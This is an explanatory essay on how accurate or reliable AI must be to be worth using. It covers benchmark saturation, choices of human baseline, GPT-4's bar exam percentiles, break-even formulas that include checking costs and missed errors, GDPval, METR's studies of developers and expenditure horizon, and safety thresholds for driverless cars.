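# How good AI must be to be useful, and how forecasters project its progress

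## What "useful" and "human-level" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions, write software, read medical scans and draft contracts, which until recently only people did. Many of them are built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text. People considering such a system have to judge how good it must be to be worth using for a given job, and those planning ahead also have to estimate when systems will be that good.

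Forecasts often skip the question of quality by aiming at "human-level" performance. *Superhuman?*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing written when OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the leading models, cites a 2023 survey that asked computer scientists when a machine will beat people at every possible task. Their average date was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. Neither date is much use to a hospital that wants software to move urgent scans to the top of the pile. The hospital needs to know when software will sort scans well enough for its purposes, which may be decades earlier, or later if it can tolerate almost no errors. To make a definite forecast, a forecaster must first specify how good the software has to be.

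People disagree about how good AI must be to matter. Some think it must outperform people. They argue that until it does, a firm or a patient is better off with the human expert, and the system is only a demonstration.

Others hold that AI is useful even before it matches people. It is cheap, fast and available at any hour, and having a person check or finish its work often costs less than having them do the whole job.

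Another view is that a system's usefulness depends most on whether it can flag the cases it will probably get wrong, so that people can handle those and leave it the rest. On this view, a more accurate system that fails without warning may be less useful than one that flags its likely errors.

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, for years the most common one, is a multiple-choice quiz on subjects from chemistry to law. According to One Useful Thing, non-specialists score about 35% on it and experts about 90% in their own fields. Several leading models now score above 90%, which makes MMLU a fair example of saturation: nearly all of its tasks are solved, so it no longer separates strong systems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no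 published MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Saturation may be the reason, though developers may have had others, such as cost.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to count how many benchmarks are saturated. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical noise they would expect from a test of that size. They turned this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

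The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how the index treats benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 91% and the fifth best 88%, the index is about 0.91 with the square root, in their "very high" band, but about 0.15 with all 400 questions, in their "low" band. The order of the benchmarks hardly changes with this choice, so the work is better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are. The index also gives a high value when the top five models all score about 40%, although nobody would call that test solved. Reaching human level is also different from saturation, since models can pass the human score while the benchmark still ranks them well.

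Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries and small changes to a task. Two AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser) can have the same average success rate but differ in reliability. For example, agent A might solve the same 80 tasks out of 100 on every try and always fail the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each try. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on one task over repeated tries. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. Agent A's owner can learn which 20 tasks not to give it, but agent B could fail on any task, so its owner has to check all its work.

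Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but reliability rose only a little. Their overall reliability score covers consistency, how well a system copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and how well its confidence predicts its failures. The evidence is narrow, since one of the benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks, but it does show that accuracy can't be used as a measure of reliability.

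AI abilities are also uneven across tasks, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI had passed the human baseline on graduate-level science questions and hard diagnostic cases, while people were well ahead on household chores and office tasks. Its figures come from work published between 2023 and 2026, and newer systems have overtaken some of them. But in any year, a system that has just matched people on a whole job will probably be far better than they are at some parts of it and still worse at others. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters by searching vastly more positions, when the grandmasters were probably still better at judging a position by intuition.

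### Choosing the human baseline

Researchers compare AI systems with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specific group of people under specific conditions. A system is "human-level" if it matches a particular baseline on a particular task, and "superhuman" if it does better than the best people at a particular task. Neither term has a fixed meaning unless the writer specifies the task and, for "human-level", the baseline.

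Two results from American law schools in 2026 show that whether AI seems "human-level" depends on the task and the people it is compared with. In a Stanford study, which Toohey (2026) reported in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, sixteen professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. At the University of Maryland, professors gave their final exams to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and graded it on the same curve as their students. It earned grades from A+ down to B+, which they judged "far short of superhuman", according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). A journalist could accurately report either that AI beats law professors or that it trails the best law students.

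The most obvious choice is which people to compare AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Each AI system would be placed at a percentile of that sample on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. A broad sample makes sense because the paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

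*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, uses a far harder human baseline. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, many of them recently at leading laboratories, had at least two of them attempt each task, and kept only the best attempt. Because the best attempts may come from different people, the baseline may be higher than any single researcher's overall performance.

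The choice between intermediate references matters too. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, the machine-learning engineer Andrew Ng gives a medical example in which a junior doctor has a 10% error rate, an experienced doctor 5%, and the strictest available reference 2%. A system with a 6% error rate is above human level compared with the junior doctor but below it compared with the experienced one. Ng advises choosing the reference by purpose. Any of the three will do for a system with a 40% error rate, but builders who want to keep improving a system with a 10% error rate need the 2% reference.

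Expert baselines can also be lower than the word "expert" suggests. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A system could beat them while getting a quarter of its answers wrong. Romero and colleagues also criticize many baselines for relying on people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid crowd workers. They propose grading tasks by the share of the world's population that could do them. On a scale with base 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. They estimate these shares by asking a language model to extrapolate from the people who took a test, so the scale's accuracy depends on how well the model represents the world's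 population.

Tools also make a large difference. In the diagnostic comparison in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the doctors were generalists who had no search tools. Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI the same instructions and tools, which is right for comparing abilities. For deciding what to use, though, it is better to give each side whatever it would have at work, where doctors can look things up. *TasteVal* falls between these two approaches, since its experts had the same AI coding assistant as the systems under test but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

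Human-level performance also depends on how much time the humans get. *TasteVal* paid its experts for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started, whereas candidates in the American bar exam answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours, under two minutes each. Rushed experts are easier for an AI to beat, which makes the comparison unfair unless the real job is also rushed.

What counts as "human-level" also depends on how well the human knows the job. A skilled newcomer is slower than a colleague who has known the files for years. Most of the programmers whom the evaluation group METR timed on its tasks were skilled newcomers, whereas the research group Epoch AI held models to the standard it expects of its own staff.

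Some work would not get done without AI. Nobody hires a translator for every foreign web page they are curious about, or a lawyer to read the terms of every app they use. A mediocre result may then be a clear gain, though a wrong dose from a chatbot can be worse than no advice. For such work, the baseline is what happens to people who go without help, which researchers seldom measure.

Researchers also sometimes assume human baselines rather than measure them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets the human score for household chores and office tasks at 100% because people do them routinely. People make mistakes at both, so the true gap between AI and humans is probably smaller than the chart shows.

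For these reasons, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people they tested, those people's qualifications, how they recruited them, the testing conditions, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Anyone who reads that a system has reached human level can ask for the same details.

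### One score, four percentiles: GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take before they can practise, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The claim spread widely, and *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) investigated its source.

GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so any percentile has to come from unofficial charts. The 90th percentile matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. But most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Repeaters still made up 71% of candidates in February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test-takers drag down bar pass rates for February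 exam* (2026). Martínez's conversion table shows how the percentile for a score of 300, just above GPT-4's, changes with the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Percentile of a score of 300 |
|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th |
| July test takers | 70th |
| First-time test takers | 64th |
| First-time test takers who passed | 48th |

GPT-4's score of 298 is just below the 69th percentile of July bar exam takers and at about the 62nd percentile of first-timers. Among those who passed, it is at the 48th percentile in Martínez's abstract and the 45th in his results. The 45th fits his other figures. About 31% of first-timers score below the usual pass mark of 270 and about 62% score below GPT-4, so about 31 of every 69 who pass, or 45%, score below GPT-4. The 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300. By either figure, GPT-4 scored slightly below the median of those who passed,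 though OpenAI had placed it in the top tenth of test takers.

The total score also hides a large gap between multiple choice and essays. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile on multiple choice and the 15th on essays. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6% against the original 75.7%. He had less faith in the essay score because the original graders did not report using the official marking guide and had no training as bar examiners.

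GPT-4's score also depended on the test conditions. It got 70.9% right when Martínez simply told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when given carefully written instructions and sample answers. That raised it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile of passing candidates on that half of the exam. The human candidates took a closed-book exam, but GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that its exam was in effect open-book.

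Martínez assumes that scores follow a bell curve and infers its width from New York pass rates, so each of his percentiles could be off by a few points. An error of that size would not put GPT-4 at the 90th percentile. More recent models have scored higher than GPT-4. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), by the legal-software vendor Descrybe, reports that three general-purpose models, all of which now have successors, answered between 177 and 187 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-4's accuracy would equate to about 151 correct answers.

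### Whether beating people is the right goal

Ng argues that a buyer learns rather little from a system beating even a well-chosen baseline. His letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, written while he was running a company that automated factory inspection, gives the example of an X-ray system that outperforms radiologists on a test set. Hospital administrators, he writes, would still have to ask about safety, bias and performance on rare conditions, and average accuracy doesn't answer those questions.

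His other objection is that a person often supplies the "right" answers, so a human's score measures only how often two people agree. *Data-Centric AI Development*, another of Ng's letters, gives an example from speech recognition. If people transcribing the same hesitation write "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time, two transcribers picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A program that always writes "um" will match the recorded answer 70% of the time, so it beats human-level performance by 12 percentage points without being any better at transcription.

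When people score low on such a test, Ng would check the instructions before trying to build a better model. *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* describes inspectors who all ignore scratches under 1 mm and reject those over 3 mm, but disagree about those in between. If they adopt a 1.5 mm cut-off, they agree more often, and a model trained on their labels also improves. Ng wants engineers "to raise, rather than beat" human performance.

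The "um" argument applies only where people judge the same input as the machine and nothing else decides who is right, a limit Ng partly acknowledges. If a biopsy settles whether the tumour was there, or a program either runs or crashes, then beating people is meaningful. The hospital argument applies more widely, but it shows only that beating people isn't enough. It doesn't settle whether a system has to beat them at all.

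In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in how people use software, says he thinks critics hold AI to a standard that no workforce meets. In his view, a useful AI has to outperform only the person who is actually available, who will on average have average ability. His "Nielsen Test" involves choosing a measure of quality for a task and using it to score both the AI and the people who normally do the task. The AI passes if it beats the people's mean score. He adds that in remote parts of poor countries, there may be nobody available to do the task.

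Nielsen is surely right that the best expert in the world is the wrong comparison for most decisions, but two parts of the case are weaker. The available experts may not be average. A specialist clinic has better doctors than average, and should compare the AI with them. Nielsen also says that average outcomes matter and outliers don't, and Ng's hospital administrators would object to that. A system could make 4 errors per 100 scans where the clinic's radiologists make 5, but miss most of the rare cancers. It would pass on accuracy, but the clinic should refuse it. Nielsen does allow for several measures with different weights, and a heavy enough weight on missed cancers would make the test give the right answer. The remaining disagreement is about who sets the weights, which the test doesn't specify.

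Even Nielsen's standard requires AI to outperform people, but One Useful Thing describes a series of thresholds that starts lower. At the lowest, people working with AI do better than either would alone. At higher thresholds, AI beats the average expert at one well-defined task, then at every task in some jobs, and finally beats everyone at everything. Forecasters have used "human-level" for several of these thresholds, which could be reached many years apart.

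The same system can also be good enough for one role but not for another. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable running on its own.

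## Working out when an AI that is worse than a person is worth using

An AI system that often fails can still save time if someone checks its work and checking is much quicker than doing the job. A short formula gives the success rate the system needs.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a person needs H hours to do a job. The person could instead run an AI system, at a cost of c, and spend v hours checking what it produces. A share p of its outputs is acceptable, and the person discards the others and does those jobs from scratch. If all the costs are in the same unit, either hours or money, the expected cost of a job is:

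c + v + (1 − p)H

The person pays for running and checking every time, but for redoing the job only when the output is bad. Without AI the job costs H, so the AI is worth using when c + v + (1 − p)H is less than H. That simplifies to:

p > (c + v)/H

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. If a job takes four hours by hand and one hour to check, and the AI costs almost nothing to run, break-even is 25%. At a success rate of 50%, the job takes one hour of checking plus, on average, two hours of redoing, for a total of three hours instead of four.

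The break-even rate depends on how long the work takes to check compared with how long it takes to do. A programmer who can test code in six minutes that would take four hours to write has a break-even rate of 2.5%, so a system that succeeds one time in twenty is worth trying. If a historian has to reread most of an archive to check a summary that would take four hours to write, checking might take three and a half hours, which would make the break-even rate 87.5%.

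Running costs are often small enough to ignore, with exceptions such as research in which the AI has to run expensive experiments. Redwood Research used METR data to compare the cost of successful AI runs with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen across successive leading models on the longest tasks each could complete half the time.

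The formula underestimates AI's usefulness in one respect, because people can often repair a bad output instead of starting again. If a repair takes two hours, the four-hour job in the example takes only two hours on average at a 50% success rate. Even if every output needed repair, the system would save an hour.

An average success rate can also mislead. Suppose that half of a law firm's contracts are routine and half are unusual, that a lawyer takes four hours to draft either kind and one hour to check an AI's draft, and that the AI succeeds on 90% of the routine ones and 10% of the unusual ones. Using the AI for everything takes an average of three hours per contract. Using it only for the routine ones lowers the average to 2.7 hours, because its success rate on the unusual ones is below break-even. The firm therefore saves time by applying the rule to each kind of work separately.

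### Errors that the checker misses

So far the checker has caught every bad output. Now suppose that a share m of the bad ones slips through, and that each of these eventually costs L hours, in repairs, refunds or harm to a customer. The expected cost becomes:

c + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL]

In the four-hour example, suppose the checker misses one bad output in ten and each miss adds 24 hours. At a 50% success rate, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × (3.6 + 2.4) = 4 hours, so using the AI no longer saves any time. The misses double the break-even success rate from 25% to 50%, even though the AI is no less accurate.

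More careful checking may recover some of the saving. If an extra half hour per job cut the misses from 10% to 2%, the expected total, including damage from errors, would fall to 3.7 hours. But when errors do little damage, checking may not be worthwhile. Without checking, the expected total is c + (1 − p)L, so if a bad output did only three hours' worth of damage, skipping the check would reduce the total to 1.5 hours.

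A fair comparison has to include people's mistakes too. Suppose the person doing the four-hour job makes an unnoticed 24-hour mistake 5% of the time. Counting those mistakes, the job takes an average of 5.2 hours without AI. With AI, it takes about 4.5 hours, including the mistakes the person makes when redoing rejected work, so the AI is again worth using, even with its missed errors. A firm that counts only the AI's errors will reject some systems that would have saved it money.

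### What GDPval found

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same formula to professional work. The OpenAI team recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing, and most ask for a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. On a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI work with a professional's work, without labels. The comparison was not fully blind, because the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

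To estimate savings, Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. Professionals estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and other experts checked those estimates. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, based on how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. Trying the model first therefore saves time if its work is good enough more than about 27% of the time. It saves money above about 24%, since a review cost $86 and the full job $361.

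Patwardhan and colleagues set p to the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work to the professional's. The last three columns below give speed relative to an expert working alone, so a figure under 1 means the work takes longer with the model.

| Model | Win rate | Model alone, no review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
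| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 finished its work 90 times as fast as the experts. Once an expert had reviewed that work and redone the failures, the speedup was only 12%, which saved about 44 minutes per job. With GPT-4o, the same process took longer than the expert working alone.

The column for repeated tries assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. This overstates the benefit of using a model that keeps failing the same tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still think their method understates the benefit overall, because people improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

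The win rate is a strict test of whether work is acceptable, because work can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, they judged about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and the rest usable, or even better than the human work. So at most about 18% of all GPT-5's outputs were unfit for use. If an employer would accept the other 82%, the job takes about 186 minutes, less than half the time an expert needs alone.

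That calculation leaves out the cost of missed errors, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Their experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is up to 1.8% of all its outputs. If reviewers missed a tenth of those, roughly one job in 550 would go badly wrong. GPT-5 saves about $54 per job at the 39% win rate, so the saving would disappear if each missed catastrophe cost around $30,000. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that, but an error in a hotel concierge's schedule almost certainly wouldn't.

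Scores have risen a great deal since the original study, in which the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. A later conference presentation of *GDPval* put the top model at about 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9%. These figures include ties, so they aren't comparable with the win rates in the table. But if 84.9% of outputs were acceptable and review still took 109 minutes, the average job would take about 170 minutes, nearly two-thirds of it spent on review. Even a perfect model could make the expert only 3.7 times as fast if the expert kept reviewing everything. At this level, reducing review time, for example with a system that flags doubtful outputs, could save more time than raising accuracy further.

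The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test and ranks models with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Claude Opus 5.5 led the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November 2026 with a rating of 1866. Ratings are set relative to an AI model fixed at 1600, so they don't measure how often Opus 5.5 matches a professional.

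An earlier version of the ranking did include people. That version rated human experts' work at about 1000 and used a panel of AI models as judges, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a rating of 1494 on that version, which implies that it would beat the human work about 94% of the time. OpenAI had reported a much lower figure, 84.9%, even with every tie counted in the model's favour. AI judges may favour AI work. Either way, the Elo ratings are a poor source for p.

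The GDPval tasks are also more fully specified than most work. Each prompt supplies the full background, whereas employees often have to work out what their manager wants and where to find the data. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. Models also won less often on longer tasks. A firm with long, vague assignments can expect a lower success rate than the headline score.

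### Comparative advantage

The value of an hour saved depends on what the person does with it, but the break-even rule counts every hour of a person's time as equally valuable. A second reason to use a worse worker is therefore that it can free the person for more valuable work. Economists call this comparative advantage, and David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why countries trade.

Suppose an engineer can produce two designs or eight test reports in an eight-hour day, and an AI system is worse at both, counting only acceptable work.

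| Worker | Designs per day | Reports per day | Designs given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| AI system | 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 |

The firm needs four reports a day. Working alone, the engineer spends half the day on them and finishes one design in the other half. If the AI writes the reports, the engineer can finish two designs. The firm's output of designs doubles, even though the engineer is twice as fast as the AI at reports, because the firm gives up a quarter of a design for each report the engineer writes and almost nothing for each one the AI writes, as the last column shows.

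The engineer may still have to check the reports. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking takes an hour a day, which leaves time for 1.75 designs. If each takes an hour, checking takes as long as writing the reports, so the AI saves no time.

The argument also fails if the firm has no second design for the engineer to work on, because the freed half-day is then worth only the wages the firm can stop paying. And the argument assumes that the firm can separate the two tasks. An engineer who learns what is wrong with a design by writing the test report would produce worse designs after handing the reports over.

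Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee workers decent pay, though people sometimes use it to reassure them. As long as AI capacity is scarce, people would still have a comparative advantage in something even if AI became better at everything. But the countries in Ricardo's example could not copy their workers, whereas a firm can copy an AI system. If running one more copy costs $5 a day and that copy does everything the engineer does, the firm has no reason to pay the engineer more than $5 a day.

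### The expenditure horizon

Some work has no clear threshold for success. Engineers can keep making a program faster for as long as someone pays them, so there is no success rate to put into the formula. For such problems, METR (2026) proposed in July the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more with a smaller budget, and the person would achieve more with a larger one.

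The measure assumes that agents start well and then run out of ideas, while people start more slowly but keep finding improvements. METR informally compares an agent to an apple picker that can reach only some of the apples. It picks those quickly, and further spending gets it very little. If agents stopped falling behind at large budgets, their curve would never cross the human one and there would be no horizon to measure. METR notes that if this happened across leading AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

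METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. METR concluded that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

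It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Each gain was equivalent to one or two human contributions. METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected some changes as too brittle to be useful.

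These horizons are very rough because the human cost is a guess based on a few people's memories. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1% speed-up cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The agents also spent 70% to 90% of their budgets on experiments, many of them probably wasteful. METR thinks a better set-up would reduce this spending but would not change the horizons dramatically.

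A buyer can save more by stopping before spending on the agent reaches its horizon. For example, an agent might achieve a 1% speed-up for its first $500 and only another 0.2% for the next $2,500. Its horizon is $3,000, because a person would also charge $3,000 for 1.2%. But the buyer should stop at $500, which is $2,000 less than a person would charge for the same 1%, and pay a person $500 for the last 0.2% instead of paying the agent $2,500. METR calls the maximum saving, here $2,000, the "cost saving" and says that it reflects an agent's economic value better than the horizon does, but is harder to estimate. This way of dividing the work resembles comparative advantage, because the agent does the part where it is relatively cheap.

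The results are already old. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…* pointed out that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all of which were out by late July. In an internal NanoGPT test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch page, Sol scored 9.69% and GPT-5.5 scored 2.65%. These scores suggest that METR's figures would be too low for newer models, but they can't be converted into horizons, because OpenAI doesn't explain what the percentages measure and its smaller model Terra scored higher than Sol, at 14.5%.

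METR also measured only agents working alone. A person who uses an agent well should do better than either would alone, but that requires knowing when to use the agent, and programmers have not always known this.

### Evidence from programmers

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Programming ought to have suited the break-even rule, since tests make much of the work easy to check. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The data came from February to June 2025.

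In the formula, a job that takes 1.19 times as long with AI has a success rate 19 percentage points below break-even. The translation is loose because developers rarely hand over a whole task and then accept or reject the result. But it shows how a capable system can slow people down. The developers were fast on code they knew well, which made H small, and they still had to read and correct what the AI wrote.

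METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

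The bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks that AI helps with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. And some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, so the times they recorded for each task were less reliable than before.

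METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data was very weak evidence of how much. That seems right, since refusing to work without a tool shows that people like it, and the earlier trial showed that developers' own estimates of their speed can be unreliable.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a whole company instead. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The firm measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. The study tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

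The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output by about 46% by April 2026, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, then kept rising with use. The gain was much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, where it was small and could have been due to chance. This fits METR's earlier finding, since the developers METR studied were working on mature projects.

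The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, and other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The firm was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on AI spending. Even so, it spent $856 per developer on its main AI tool in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request, which is little compared with a programmer's pay.

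Checking was a larger problem. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. In the formula's terms, the firm kept its costs down by reducing v, the human time spent on checking. This risks raising m, the share of bad work that slips through.

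He and colleagues found no sign of this in the firm's records. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but could miss security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain over several years, which is where L may be largest. A firm can also double the amount of code it merges without releasing much more finished software.

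Review has also declined elsewhere, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for most of it.

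## Recognising the uses where AI must match or exceed people

The break-even rule favours weak systems only because someone catches most of their failures before they do harm. The case for a higher threshold is strongest where nobody can catch the failures in time.

### Work that nobody checks

A passenger in a driverless taxi can't review the car's decision to turn left before the car turns. A person could sit at the wheel and watch, but people are bad at watching for rare errors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, sees this problem in systems that steer but need a driver ready to take over. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the monotony of supervising makes drivers less attentive, and many of them trust the system too much.

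Without a checker, an AI costs c + (1 − p)L per job, where L is the cost of a bad output, and a person costs H + (1 − q)L, where q is the share of jobs the person gets right. The AI is therefore cheaper when:

p > q − (H − c)/L

A spam filter can be worse than a person at sorting mail, even though nobody checks most of what it does, because losing a newsletter does little harm. When a failure costs far more than the labour saved, the saving justifies almost no extra failures, so the AI has to be about as reliable as the person.

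On cost alone, driverless cars wouldn't quite have to match human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that for every million miles human drivers travel there, they have about 0.21 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, or about one per million five-mile rides. If each crash did $5 million of harm and removing the driver saved $15 a ride, a driverless taxi could have nearly four times as many serious crashes before the added harm exceeded the savings. Few people would accept that trade. The main reason to hold driverless cars to a human standard is that many of the people hurt would be pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who saved nothing on the fare and never agreed to the risk.

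It is harder to settle how much better than people self-driving cars should be. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled future road deaths in 500 scenarios. They varied, among other things, how quickly people buy the cars and how quickly the cars improve. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples.

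| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term.

Cars that are 10% safer would not save many lives without further improvement. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so such cars would have saved about 3,700 of them even if they had driven every mile. Cars that were 90% safer would have saved about 33,000. In the model, early release saves more lives because people start switching sooner and because the cars learn from the miles they drive, which makes them about 90% safer by 2035. The assumption about learning is open to doubt. If a company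 can make its cars that safe with a limited fleet, delaying general sale until then would lead to far fewer extra deaths than the example suggests.

Kalra thought the right threshold for releasing the cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. If they were released as soon as they beat the average driver, she thought a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

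Surveys suggest that few people would use a car that only just passed the lower threshold. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans. It asked 873 of them how safe a driverless taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the rest the same about a taxi with a human driver. Only 11% would accept a driverless taxi that was 10% safer than the average driver. Most respondents also thought highly of their own driving, and the median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

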